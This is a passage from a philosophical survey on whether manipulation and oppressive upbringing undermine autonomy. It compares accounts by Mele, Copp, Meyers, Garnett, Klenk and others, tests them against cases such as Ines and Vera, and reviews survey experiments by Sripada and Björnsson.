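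Mele calls this a negative historical requirement. To be responsible, a person must lack a history of this kind, but she needn't have any history at all. He requires no more than this because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, he sees no reason she couldn't have her values autonomously, even though she has never done anything.

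The new conditions are so specific that they probably don't apply to Ines. A woman who bargains with her husband has surely wanted to let him have his way now and then, so her old values didn't rule out a desire to defer. One new preference may not amount to a radical change in her system of values, and her career and opinions may still give her reasons to refuse him. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, writes that accounts with this many conditions remind him of legal contracts. He suggests that even unnoticed manipulation constrains a person if it works strongly against the character she had before. This condition is simpler and fits Ines's case better.

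De Marco proposes that an influence that bypasses someone's capacities may reduce her responsibility to different degrees, depending on how many attitudes it changes, how strong and central they are, and how much chance she has to evaluate them. If we apply this to autonomy, Ines lost some of hers on the first morning, though less than Sally did. De Marco also allows that people can recover responsibility for acting on such attitudes once they have had a proper opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or integrate them with their other values. By that standard, Ines could regain the autonomy she lost.

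### Taking responsibility

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a history of the right kind as well as the absence of a bad one. As Mele describes their view, a person is directly responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation, is her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

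1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
2. She sees herself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude when she acts from that mechanism.
3. She bases these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

The third makes the requirement historical if the evidence has to include the results of things she has done. Mele doubts that the evidence has to include them. He imagines Phil, a kind man who for years has believed on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for such attitudes. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects most readers to find it hard to deny him that credit just because his belief about himself didn't come from experience.

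Ines took responsibility for her own deliberation long before the operation, and she had excellent evidence for doing so. Fischer and Ravizza could still say that she hadn't taken responsibility for the mechanism operating the next morning, but then they would have to explain why one new preference creates a new mechanism. Falling in love changes what a person cares about at least as much, and nobody thinks that she must then take responsibility for her deliberation again.

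Vera probably meets the requirement too. Her parents thanked her when she gave way and scolded her when she insisted, so she had plenty of evidence that her choices mattered and that people would hold them against her. She would fail it only if her family had treated her as a permanent child whose choices other people answered for. The requirement is therefore useful for criticizing upbringings that fail to teach children they are answerable for their choices, but oppressive families usually do teach their daughters this, by blaming them.

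### What a small child has to bypass

The main difficulty for any test of bypassing is that Vera, at three, couldn't examine a value and decide whether to keep it. If a process bypasses every capacity it doesn't engage, even one the person hasn't developed yet, then toddlers acquire all their values through bypassing, including kindness and a belief in equality. If only existing capacities can be bypassed, then toddlers acquire hardly any values that way, however oppressive their parents are. Either way, the test gives the same result for Vera at three as for a girl whose parents taught her that husbands and wives are equals.

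Diana chose Ernie's zygote before he had any capacities to bypass, and De Marco concedes that if people like Ernie aren't responsible, bypassing views can't explain why. Early socialization raises the same problem, so someone who thinks that Vera's early childhood damaged her autonomy also needs another explanation.

Mele thinks manipulation can excuse a child, but his reasons don't apply to Vera. He describes Mickey, a nice boy whom manipulators turn into a rascal, and Mike, a rascal whom they make nice overnight and who is kind to a playmate the next day. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for this kindness, and he admits that his own four conditions can't explain why. He points out that Mike's new values are very different from the ones the manipulators erased, and that Mike would have had no chance of behaving well without the new ones. Vera's parents didn't erase anything,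 and she wouldn't have acted on a rival set of values if they had left her alone, because a three-year-old whom everyone left alone would not have formed views on marriage.

As Vera grew older, she had more capacities that her parents could engage or bypass. Mele's 1995 wording covers even "relatively modest" ones, so the test starts to apply well before adulthood. Suppose that at nine she asked why her brother never had to clear the table, and her mother explained that God made men to lead and women to help them. Vera thought about this and decided it fitted everything else she knew. Her mother gave her a bad reason but still engaged her judgment. If her father had instead hit her for asking, he would have kept her from using her judgment. A patient, affectionate upbringing can therefore pass a bypassing test even if it is thoroughly oppressive, and parents who enforce equality with a slap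 can fail it.

Defenders of the test might reply that the influences on Vera added up. De Marco considers a version of Plum who receives mild signals from a manipulator throughout his life. Each signal is easy to resist, but Plum eventually decides to kill. De Marco points out that this life can be described as accumulating pressure or, equally well, as a long series of choices that Plum controlled, and De Marco isn't sure how people would judge the case. Vera's adolescence was somewhat similar, with a sermon one week and an aunt's praise for her good temper the next. But De Marco stipulates that Plum has control over what he does at each point, and it is hardest to believe that Vera had such control in the years when she was learning the most.

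### From the cult recruit to the child

Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that ordinary socialization doesn't compromise autonomy. On his view, an autonomous person governs her life by her values, which are stable concerns and policies that are part of how she sees herself. She feels good or bad about herself depending on how well she lives up to them. He thinks people without a society would probably have no values in this sense, because their lives would be determined by need and they would lack the ideas and shared norms from which values develop. Socialization would then help make autonomy possible.

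Copp compares several cases to explain why a childhood isn't like a conversion. The first three are about Mr Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult and takes on its values.

1. Members of the cult subtly threaten to withdraw their acceptance unless Mr Lonely adopts their values. They manipulate him, and this compromises his autonomy.
2. The members have no such intention, and neither they nor Mr Lonely realize how much pressure he is under. He could have understood what was happening and decided whether to resist it, but he did neither. He is less than fully autonomous while his values change.
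3. Mr Lonely sees what joining will do to his values. He cares about friendship and belonging, so he decides to let it happen. His autonomy need not suffer at all, which means that a group can deeply influence someone's values without compromising it.
4. Engineers build a robot, implant values in it and switch it on. They don't interfere with an autonomous agent, because there is no agent until they have finished. If the robot goes on to govern its life by those values, it may well be autonomous.
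5. A small child has no values and can't understand or control her socialization. Like the engineers, the people who raise her help to create an agent. Even if they manipulate her, they don't manipulate someone who would otherwise be autonomous, so "there is no autonomy to undermine".

The argument explains why Vera's lack of control over her early values doesn't count against her, since she lacked the capacity that Mr Lonely had but failed to use. The argument also gives a clear reason to treat her differently from Ines, who was already running her own life when someone interfered.

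It is less successful in showing that Vera is autonomous now. A baby whose eyes never formed hasn't lost her sight, but she still can't see. Similarly, an upbringing that undermines no existing autonomy may still fail to produce an autonomous adult. Copp's own account allows for this, because he says that an autonomous agent can reconsider her values and change them. If the engineers built a robot that could never question its values, it wouldn't be autonomous by his standard, even though they hadn't taken away any autonomy it already had.

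Copp's conclusion is also a generalization that allows exceptions. He compares such claims to the statement that fish eggs develop into fish, which is true of the eggs' nature even though predators eat most of them. He can therefore hold that socialization normally produces people capable of autonomy while accepting that some upbringings don't. The comparison with the robot also weakens as a child grows. The engineers finish their work before they switch the robot on, but Vera's parents were still teaching her deference when she was fourteen. By then she could partly understand what they were doing, which puts her closer to Mr Lonely in the second case than to the robot.

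### Separate rules for beginners

McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, recommends combining Mele's historical requirement for developed agents with a nonhistorical theory for those just starting out, such as toddlers. For these beginners he proposes Little Agent Internalism, which underlies his verdict on children like Mickey. On this view, what matters is whether the content of their first values impairs their moral agency, not how they acquired those values.

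With this combination, we can fault what happened to Ines without faulting Vera's parents for giving her values she didn't choose. Whether it separates her upbringing from an ordinary one depends on what they taught her. A girl who believes husbands should decide about money can still recognize cruelty, keep promises and feel guilty, so that belief doesn't seem to impair her moral agency. If we extend McKenna's idea from responsibility to autonomy, a more damaging lesson would be that her own opinions are worthless, since she needs to give them some weight to govern herself. We could then object to some oppressive upbringings without condemning ordinary ones. But we would be judging upbringings by what the parents taught, so the theory would no longer be purely procedural, at least for children.

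Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers also distinguish an initial stage from a later one, but they judge the initial stage by its effect on the adult the child will become. They don't require informed consent, since a small child can't give it. They ask whether a value, or the method of instilling it, will subvert her responsibility for what she later does. Parents who teach a girl to be honest by example and correction pass this test. They would fail it if they made her so terrified of lying that as an adult she couldn't lie even to save someone's life. Once she has matured, further changes to her values must come about under her own control, so the alteration of Ines fails the test for adults.

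Vera passes the test as Haji and Cuypers state it, because a deferential wife can be fully responsible for what she does. We could instead test whether her upbringing left her able to govern herself later. This explains how an upbringing can go wrong better than bypassing does, without implying that ordinary parents do wrong merely by influencing their children. But the result depends on which standard of adult self-government we choose. On Frankfurt's theory, Vera already governs herself, so her upbringing can't have prevented it.

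Weimer offers a more demanding standard, based on a case of Mele's. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so she can study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous but can't stop wanting the drug. Her desire was autonomous when she developed it but no longer is. Weimer adds a second addict, who could give up heroin if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from ever thinking rationally about whether she should. He concludes that to be autonomous, people must be able to notice when new information calls a value into question, reconsider it rationally, and change it if that seems best. Luther could be autonomous even if he couldn't have abandoned his protest that day, but not if he couldn't have taken in reliable evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries.

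Suppose Vera learned that her husband had gambled away half their savings. If she could see this as a reason to stop leaving the money to him, and could take over the accounts, her deference meets Weimer's condition even if she never needs to use these abilities. Her deference fails the condition if her upbringing left her unable to consider that he might be wrong. The condition also counts against a woman whose parents taught her that couples must share every task equally, if she can't see that her husband's illness changes what is fair. So it singles out rigid upbringings, whatever they teach. It applies to Ines in the same way as to Vera, which is why Weimer treats it as an addition to a historical theory, not a replacement for one.

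### Skills that an upbringing can stunt

In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competency made up of many skills, including introspection, imagination, reasoning and the ability to stand up to other people. People use these skills to find out what they want, decide what sort of person to be and act accordingly. The skills need practice, and Meyers argues that a traditional feminine upbringing stunts some of them because it encourages girls to attend to other people's feelings more than to assert their own wishes.

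She also distinguishes episodic autonomy, which concerns what to do in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, which concerns how to live. Vera might have a good deal of episodic autonomy. She may run the church fundraiser skilfully, choose her children's school and know how to handle a difficult neighbour. But she may never have practised asking whether she wants to be this kind of wife.

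Meyers's repair comes closest of these to explaining why many people think that oppressive upbringings do special harm. It doesn't imply that parental influence is harmful in itself, since children need a great deal of it to acquire these skills. It doesn't rule out any particular preference either, so a woman with well-developed skills could still choose to defer. It also accounts for damage that began before the child had any capacities to bypass, because the skills can fail to develop, just as a child whom nobody speaks to doesn't learn to talk.

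But it doesn't exactly separate oppressive upbringings from ordinary ones. Parents who believe in equality but punish every disagreement may stunt their daughter's skills as badly as Vera's parents stunted hers. Some women also develop these skills under severe restrictions. The Pirzadi women who complain about the burqa and use it to slip off to the cinema can evidently form their own opinions and act on some of them. A woman whose community taught her to obey may still have these skills, so we have to find out in each case what she can do.

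Ines's case raises the opposite problem, because the operation left her skills as they were. By Meyers's standard she may be as competent as ever, so we still need the idea of bypassing to explain what went wrong. If both ideas are right, the two women may each lack some autonomy for different reasons. Someone bypassed Ines's ability to control her values, whereas Vera may never have fully developed that ability.

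### Indoctrination that works through reasoning

Some indoctrination doesn't bypass reasoning. Pérez de Calleja (2019), in *Autonomy and Indoctrination*, describes a subtle but powerful kind whose victims reflectively acquire and endorse the views and values that others want them to adopt. She holds that these people are not self-governing when they do this, and that none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain why. To explain it, she proposes an emotional condition on autonomous reasoning and endorsement.

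Mr Lonely shows why such a condition is attractive. Suppose he reads the cult's books, raises objections and finds the answers convincing. He is using his capacities throughout, but his terror of being alone again makes the answers seem better than they are. If we checked only whether he reasoned, we would miss the problem. The same may be true of Vera, who at nine found her mother's explanation about God and men persuasive. If she accepted it partly because she was afraid of losing her mother's love, it is less reassuring that she thought it over.

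A condition of this kind has to be quite narrow, however. Every child depends on her parents and wants their approval, including the girl who learns at the same age that spouses are equals. If reasoning under the influence of that need can't be autonomous, nobody's early convictions are autonomous, whether their upbringing was ordinary or oppressive. A narrower condition would be violated only when parents make their affection depend on the child believing what they say. Many loving but very traditional parents would meet this condition, and some progressive ones wouldn't. To apply it to Vera, we would need to know how her mother treated her when she wasn't convinced.

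## Whether it matters that someone planned or hid the influence

Mele's test gives the same result whether a manipulator or a brain tumour changed someone's values. But the most obvious difference between Ines and Vera is that a manipulator decided what Ines would want, so only Ines is carrying out someone else's plan when she defers.

### Why a planner might matter

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, examine theories that hold that being subject to another agent's will makes a person less free and less responsible. These theories are about freedom and responsibility, so we would have to extend them to cover autonomy. Their main attraction is that, unlike theories based on bypassing, they can explain why Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed, seems less responsible than Bernie, his undesigned double.

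Gideon Yaffe's version comes closest to an upbringing. He imagines a boy whom someone confines in a dark room from an early age to make him docile and unlikely to rebel against a monarch. A second boy undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. If the first boy had begun to develop differently, his captor would have corrected him, but no one would have corrected the second. So fewer possible lives are open to the first boy, and Yaffe thinks this is why manipulation restricts his freedom more than misfortune would.

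On this account, the harm comes from the captor's readiness to correct the boy, not from the plan as such. Yaffe allows that a robot tutor with no intentions could do the correcting. Vera's relatives could therefore limit her freedom without planning her character. Suppose that whenever she answered back as a girl, her mother scolded her, her aunt stopped inviting her and the priest had a quiet word with her. They would have been correcting her much as the captor corrects the boy. Ines's manipulator altered her once and left, so he may have ruled out fewer possible lives for her than they did for Vera.

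De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator doesn't have to stay and watch. The psychologists who turned Sally into a killer could have died as soon as they finished, and she would still seem not to be responsible. They suggest Yaffe could answer that manipulators with enough knowledge can do all their correcting in advance.

Robyn Repko Waller relies on the manipulator's intention instead. On her view, someone deserves less praise or blame for an action if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless she deliberately got that agent to intend it. De Marco and Cyr point out that a friend who suggests a chocolate bar to someone cranky also meets these conditions. They also describe versions of Sally's story in which the result is an accident. In one, the psychologists neither intended nor foresaw that she would kill a second neighbour, who saw her disposing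 of the body. In another, they wanted her to bake a pie for a neighbour and turned her into a murderer by mistake. Sally seems no more responsible in these versions than in the original. Similarly, if Ines's manipulator had only wanted to cure her snoring and made her deferential by mistake, the preference would be no more her own.

### A causal test for the source of an action

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a test that doesn't mention intentions. They look for the causal source of an action, the earlier cause most strongly connected with it. De Marco and Cyr explain that, for a connection to be strong, changing the cause should change the result in a predictable way, as a champion darts player's choice of target predicts where the dart will land. The connection should also survive changes in the background conditions. Shooting someone in the heart has a more stable connection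 with their death than shooting them in the leg, because a nearby doctor could more easily save them from the leg wound.

Deery and Nahmias hold that people are fully free and responsible only if the causal source of their action lies in their own psychology. Suppose Ernie decides to steal something and does. If his sister had texted him that she had landed on Mars, he would have been so proud of her that he forgot about the theft. His decision would not have led to the theft in those circumstances, but Diana's would have, because she would have foreseen the message and designed him differently. Her decision is therefore more strongly connected to what he does, so she is the source of his action. Nobody else's decision is connected to Bernie's actions in this way, so he is the source of his own actions.

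To apply the test to Ines, suppose a recruiter offers her a job that would be inconvenient for her husband. She decides at breakfast and has until evening to reply. We can compare two kinds of manipulator, both of whom want her to refuse, across four ways the day might go. The far-sighted manipulator foresaw all four possibilities and would have altered her brain differently to suit each. The short-sighted one implanted a preference for deferring and didn't think about what would happen afterwards.

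| What happens that day | Does her breakfast decision settle the outcome? | Does the far-sighted manipulator's choice? | Does the short-sighted manipulator's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She wakes in a contrary mood | Yes, whichever way she decides | Yes, he would have allowed for her mood | No, she accepts |
| A colleague changes her mind at lunch | No | Yes | No |
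| The employer doubles the salary in the afternoon | No | Yes | No |

The far-sighted manipulator's choice determines the outcome in all four circumstances, Ines's in two, and the short-sighted manipulator's in one. So if the far-sighted manipulator altered Ines, that manipulator would be the source of what she does, but if the short-sighted one did, she would be the source herself. The manipulator in the original story seems to be short-sighted, so Ines passes the test. In real life there is no fixed list of circumstances to count, and a different list could change the result.

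Vera's town has no planner, but its institutions may back one another up. Suppose the recruiter approaches her instead. If a friend persuades her at lunch to accept the job, her mother calls that afternoon to talk her out of it. If the employer doubles the salary, the priest warns her that money can harm a marriage. The school sends children home at noon, so someone has to be there anyway. These people don't coordinate, but each makes up for the others' failures, so Vera refuses the job in every case.

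Whether the town is then the source of Vera's refusal depends on how we describe the town. No single institution is the source, because if the priest had encouraged her to take the job, her mother and the school timetable would still have been enough to stop her. But we could treat the town's shared expectation of wives as one cause. If the town had expected wives to have careers, Vera would probably have taken the job, and this would hold even if many details of her life were different. The test doesn't require the cause to have a mind, so it seems to allow that an arrangement nobody designed can be the source of what a person does.

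Hannah Tierney and David Glick raise a problem that also applies to the town. When a mob boss orders a murder, his decision has the more stable connection with the victim's death. But the hitman chooses when and how to kill, so changes in his decision predict more about the murder. Neither decision has the stronger connection overall, so the test doesn't identify a source. The town ensures that Vera defers to her husband, but not which favours she does him or how she does them. So even a town that conditions her very thoroughly need not be the source of particular things she does.

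How thoroughly real communities control their members' choices is an empirical question. If several of Vera's schoolmates left for the city and married as equals, the town had much less control than Diana did. A town that enforced equal marriage just as tightly would be as much the source of its daughters' choices as Vera's town is of hers. That may be the right result, since those girls had few other lives open to them either, but it implies that the problem is tight control rather than oppression.

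### Natalie and the storm

The main objection to requiring a manipulator is that a natural event can have the same effect. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally. One night an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values just as the psychologists changed Sally's. She then deliberates much as Sally did and kills her neighbour. Many readers will excuse her as they excuse Sally, although nobody manipulated her. Defenders of manipulator-focused views are often willing to say that Natalie is responsible, but then they have to explain why Sally has a better excuse when neither woman had any say in the change.

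Deery and Nahmias's test has a further problem, because a manipulator can succeed by luck. De Marco and Cyr imagine a beginner who succeeds in turning a kind woman named Nelida into a killer, but most of his later patients die on the operating table, and another develops a strange obsession. Because his choice was so unreliably connected to what Nelida did, the test counts her as the source of the killing. In another story, a coffee cup falls on the button of a value-changing machine in a truck, and the signal hits a woman on a passing bus. The test seems to excuse her if the driver was already on his way to her house to use the machine on her, but not if she was a stranger to him. It is hard to see why his plans should affect her responsibility.

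If Natalie isn't responsible, people can lose responsibility without anyone planning it, and presumably they can lose autonomy that way too. So the fact that nobody planned Vera's upbringing isn't enough to defend it. But Natalie's case isn't evidence against the upbringing either, because the storm destroyed values Natalie already had, while Vera's parents didn't destroy any of Vera's.

A planner may make a loss of autonomy worse, even though a person can lose autonomy without one, so the storm example doesn't prove that planners are irrelevant. Theories based on bypassing can explain Natalie's case but not Ernie's, and De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing theory has some counterintuitive result.

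### Interference while someone is deciding

Buckareff gives other agents a special role in a narrower range of cases. He claims that Plum performs no intentional action in Pereboom's first case, where neuroscientists intervene just before Plum deliberates. On his view, a person exercises agency only if she forms an intention herself in response to reasons and then guides what follows until she has carried it out. Plum meets the first requirement because he himself forms the intention to make up his mind. He fails the second because the scientists, rather than Plum, guide his deliberation by making him weigh his reasons in a way that ensures the decision they want.

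Pereboom holds that agency survives brief outside influences. For example, news that the home team lost can make a fan more selfish for a while, but he still makes his own decisions. Buckareff answers that the fan is responding to his surroundings and that nobody is steering him towards a particular decision. Buckareff also accepts that if surgeons replaced a damaged part of Plum's brain with a device that enabled him to make up his mind, Plum's decisions would still be his own, because the device would not serve anyone else's goals.

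This argument doesn't separate Ines from Vera, because Ines's manipulator finished before she woke up and nobody interferes when she considers her husband's wishes at breakfast. Buckareff says little about Pereboom's later cases, including the training community, and is unsure how best to answer them. His argument would apply to Ines if the manipulator pressed a button whenever she was about to disagree with her husband. But then her problem would be that someone else was making her decisions, not that she had acquired a new preference.

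### Being hard to push around

Even if nobody planned a woman's values, other people may be able to take advantage of them. Garnett argues in *The Autonomous Life* that a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their wills, whether or not anyone is controlling her at the moment. A slave whose master leaves him alone still lacks autonomy, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Someone who is very hard to manipulate may be highly autonomous even if a manipulator succeeds once.

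Someone can influence a person without subjecting her to his will. If he changes her options, for example by threatening her, he subjects her to his will only if she can't reasonably be expected to refuse. If he changes her preferences, he does so only if he intends the change and she would not endorse his intention if she knew about it. Her endorsement doesn't count if it results from earlier subjection. A hypnotist who helps a smoker quit at his request doesn't subject him to her will, but she does if she also secretly gives him a desire to buy her book.

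Ines was subject to her manipulator's will. But hardly anyone could resist secret brain surgery, so its success doesn't mean she was easier to control than other people. On Garnett's view, she loses autonomy if the new preference makes her easier for her husband to use. She might endorse his influence over her, but her endorsement doesn't count if it comes from the operation.

Nobody designed Vera's character, but her mother, her teachers and her priest each wanted her to learn certain things. Garnett accepts that nobody fully escapes the control of the people who raised and taught them. He compares two imaginary schools, Indoctrination High and Enlightened College. Both instil beliefs and values, but Indoctrination High prevents its pupils from questioning them, while Enlightened College teaches its pupils to examine them. Graduates of Indoctrination High go on acting just as their teachers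 intended. Graduates of Enlightened College revise what they learned in ways their teachers couldn't predict, so their teachers have less control over them as adults.

The implications are less clear when no single will directs the influence. Suppose Vera learned to defer mostly from jokes, films and other people's marriages. Garnett extends his point about schools to the wider culture, but his definition of subjection requires someone with desires or intentions, and a custom has neither. The custom may still have left Vera easy to control. If she learned to think her judgment is worse than other people's, she may give up a well-founded opinion as soon as her husband disagrees. Garnett thinks such a person lacks autonomy even if everyone around her is kind, since an unscrupulous person could easily use her. So on his theory, social conditioning can reduce autonomy without any will behind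 it, by making later control easier.

The theory also has the awkward consequence that arrogance can increase autonomy, because someone too arrogant to take advice is hard to control. Garnett accepts this, though he considers arrogance an unattractive way to gain autonomy. Under the theory, a storm that changed a woman's values without making her easier to control would leave her as autonomous as before. He can reply that his theory is about a person's autonomy as a whole, not her autonomy over particular preferences, but then we still need another theory to explain how the storm affected her.

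### Hidden influence

Secrecy might matter more than planning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. Someone who persuades her gives her reasons or incentives that she can assess, and someone who coerces her leaves her only one acceptable option. In both cases she knows what is happening and can take it into account. She can't do this when she is manipulated, because she doesn't fully understand why she is acting as she is. Their account therefore focuses on whether she is aware of the influence, not whether she responds to it rationally.

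Susser and colleagues give two examples about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, his friends parade fine martinis in front of him and he gives in. He knew what they were doing and could have tried to defend himself, so they didn't manipulate him. In the second, other friends secretly plan to keep him sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. The plan works, and Susser and colleagues say these friends did manipulate him, although he would agree that he made the better decision. By this standard, someone manipulated Ines too, but Vera's teachers did not manipulate her as long as they taught her openly.

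In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn calls an influence covert if it works only when the person is unaware of it, whether or not anyone hid it. One example is the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. He could hardly go on thinking they were sour if he realized he had started to think so because he couldn't reach them.

This notion is broader in that it covers influences nobody planned, but it doesn't seem to cover everything that Susser and colleagues call hidden. The martini lover might have stayed sober even if he had known why his friends posted the articles, since their motive doesn't change how many calories alcohol has. Ines's case is mixed, because she had to be asleep and unsuspecting for the manipulator to install her preference, but the preference might go on influencing her even if she found out.

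Some of Vera's upbringing may have been covert in Colburn's sense. Her mother's lessons about marriage were not, since they worked in the open. But suppose Vera also came to admire deferential women because her family praised her whenever she gave way to her brother. If she would stop admiring such women once she realized this, the influence was covert, even though her family wasn't hiding anything. A girl who believes in equal marriage may have acquired some of her convictions in the same way, so covert influence isn't limited to oppressive upbringings.

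Manipulation can also be open, which is a problem for both accounts if they are meant to cover all manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though his tactic is obvious. In another example, an employee is competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He makes no secret of his aim as he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman was manipulating a customer would depend on how observant the customer was.

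Susser and colleagues would presumably treat the relapse like their first martini example and say that the rival coerced her if the temptation was irresistible, and persuaded her with a bad reason if it wasn't. This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "manipulation", but the examples also make openness a weak defence of Vera's upbringing, because openness protects people only if they can use what they know. Her mother may have told her openly that it would break her heart to see her live like the divorced woman next door. An adult who notices the purpose of such a remark can discount it, but a child of seven may notice that her mother wants something and still be unable to discount the remark.

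### Careless influence and injustice

By Klenk's definition, a manipulator must be careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the person, but need not hide anything. Many parents of small children fit this definition because they use whatever works, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The definition still requires someone with an aim, and whether a parent meets it depends on how they teach, not what they teach. Vera's mother probably wasn't manipulating her when she explained why God wants wives to defer, because she was trying to show Vera what she took to be good reasons. A father who gets his son to do half the housework by bribing him with sweets may well be manipulating him.

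Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way, partly to explain how machines without intentions could manipulate people. Iago wrongs Othello by scheming against him, and this explains why Othello believes his wife is unfaithful and kills her. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

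The account does not require a manipulator, because an injustice can continue even if no one is directly responsible for it now. Klenk applies the account to Vasanti, and treats her years of abuse as the injustice that explains why she accepted her marriage. He draws on David Enoch, whom he reads as holding that such a preference is non-autonomous because an injustice caused it.

This account can include some oppressive upbringings without including ordinary ones. An injustice explains Ines's preference, since nobody had the right to operate on her. An injustice also explains Vera's preference if her town unjustly denied girls an education or an income and she would not otherwise have wanted to defer. But an injustice need not explain the convictions of a girl whose parents taught her that spouses are equals, and none explains the values Natalie acquired because of the storm. Tests based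 on planning, secrecy or bypassing don't group the cases this way.

But the account depends on a theory of justice. People who see nothing unjust in Vera's upbringing will deny that she was manipulated, and they are probably the same people who already thought she was autonomous. The account must also specify which explanations count. Enoch imagines a hostage in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, who comes to love playing it. Klenk denies that her passion is manipulated, because it would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice.

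But a woman might become a lifelong campaigner for equal pay only because her employer cheated her. An injustice then seems to explain her commitment much as it explains Vera's preference, yet few people would call her commitment manipulated. Klenk also thinks that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so we can't tell from his account alone whether Vera is autonomous. We could conclude that she isn't by adding Enoch's claim that injustice makes the resulting preferences non-autonomous, but we would then have to explain why the same claim doesn't apply to the campaigner.

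## Survey experiments on how people judge manipulated and badly raised agents

Many arguments about manipulation assume that readers will judge a case in a particular way. Mele expects most readers to excuse Sally, and Pereboom expects them to excuse Plum. Experimental philosophers test such assumptions by giving short stories to people outside the debate, changing a detail and comparing the answers. Sripada gives two reasons for doing this. Readers may imagine the same story differently, and psychologists have found that people are bad at identifying which feature of a situation caused their own reaction. Björnsson adds in *Outsourcing the deep self* that philosophers' reactions may come from theories they already hold.

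### A scripted childhood

In Sripada's first study, 240 people read about Bill, who hates a woman named Mrs. White. After thinking calmly about his own values, he kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, also wants her dead. In one version, Dr. Z takes the infant Bill from an orphanage and raises him to want to kill Mrs. White, rewarding the right behaviour and scripting the major events of his life. Bill never finds out. In the other version, another family adopts Bill before Dr. Z can begin, and Bill comes to hate Mrs. White by chance.

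When Bill's hatred arose by chance, 91 per cent of participants agreed that he killed of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent when Dr. Z had raised him. Average agreement fell from 6.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement (Sripada's own scale runs the other way). Average agreement that Bill was morally responsible fell less, from 6.5 to 4.8, so on the whole participants still held Bill responsible when Dr. Z had raised him.

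Sripada wanted to know whether people were reacting to Bill's lack of ultimate control over his values or to damage the manipulation had done to him. He asked about two kinds of damage. One was corrupted information, such as Bill acting on lies about Mrs. White or never learning why killing is wrong. The other was a conflict with his deeper self, meaning the killing didn't reflect who he truly is.

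To see roughly how the statistical method works, suppose people who work from home are happier than others and also sleep more. If the difference in happiness disappears when we compare only people who sleep equally long, sleep may explain it. Sripada similarly compared participants' judgments about Bill's free will while holding constant their judgments about his information and his deeper self. These two kinds of judgment accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of Dr. Z's plan, and the remainder was not statistically significant. He concluded that people call Bill unfree because they think the manipulation damaged him.

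One of Sripada's six statements about damage is that Bill's upbringing kept him ignorant of other, non-violent ways of acting. This is close to a common complaint about Vera's childhood, that she saw hardly any other kind of marriage in her town. The statement explained the least of the six. Taken alone, it accounted for about 10 per cent of the effect, which was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 120 people read the Dr. Z version with an extra paragraph. It said that Bill had learned about morality and various ways to live, that he knew the truth about Mrs. White, and that his core values permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent agreed that he killed of his own free will. So most people will call someone free even if another person planned his whole childhood around a murder, provided they hear that his education was otherwise normal.

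### Which judgment comes first

Björnsson argues that the wording of Sripada's statements biased the result. In one statement about the deeper self, Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and in another, Dr. Z constrained him. Someone could agree with both because she thinks Dr. Z was the ultimate cause of the killing, the explanation Sripada meant to rule out. Participants may also have reasoned in the opposite order, first deciding that Bill wasn't really to blame and then inferring that the real Bill didn't want to kill anyone. The second study fits this suspicion, because the extra paragraph made Bill seem much freer but hardly changed what people thought about his deeper self.

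Björnsson repeated the first study with 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. He removed Dr. Z from the statements about the deeper self and added a statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. The average rating for free will, responsibility and deserved punishment fell from 6.6 to 5.1 when Dr. Z had raised Bill. This time 43 per cent of the effect remained after Björnsson accounted for information and the deeper self.

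Björnsson then compared many possible causal models of the judgments, looking for those that fitted the answers well without being too complicated. In the best models, judgments about free will and outside control influenced judgments about the deeper self. The odds favoured these models over the best one running in Sripada's direction by more than 100 to 1. Björnsson also reanalysed Sripada's data. The order of the judgments favoured Sripada, but the best model also included an effect of manipulation that neither kind of damage explained.

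Björnsson's wording is clearly better, so his survey is good evidence that the two kinds of damage don't explain the whole reaction. It is weaker evidence that people care about ultimate control. As he acknowledges, participants could be reacting to the bypassing of Bill's capacities or to another person's interference, and he measured neither. A participant with either of these in mind might well agree that factors outside Bill's control explained the killing. Such factors also explain why a girl whose parents taught her that spouses are equals believes it, and few people would call her unfree.

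### Planning and bypassing

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tested whether a planner matters when the person who acts faces the same situation with or without one. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry workers hear that a nearby village has plenty of food, so they raid it and kill innocent people. The government causes the destruction to provoke the attack in one version and by accident in the other. The workers don't know the government's intent in either version.

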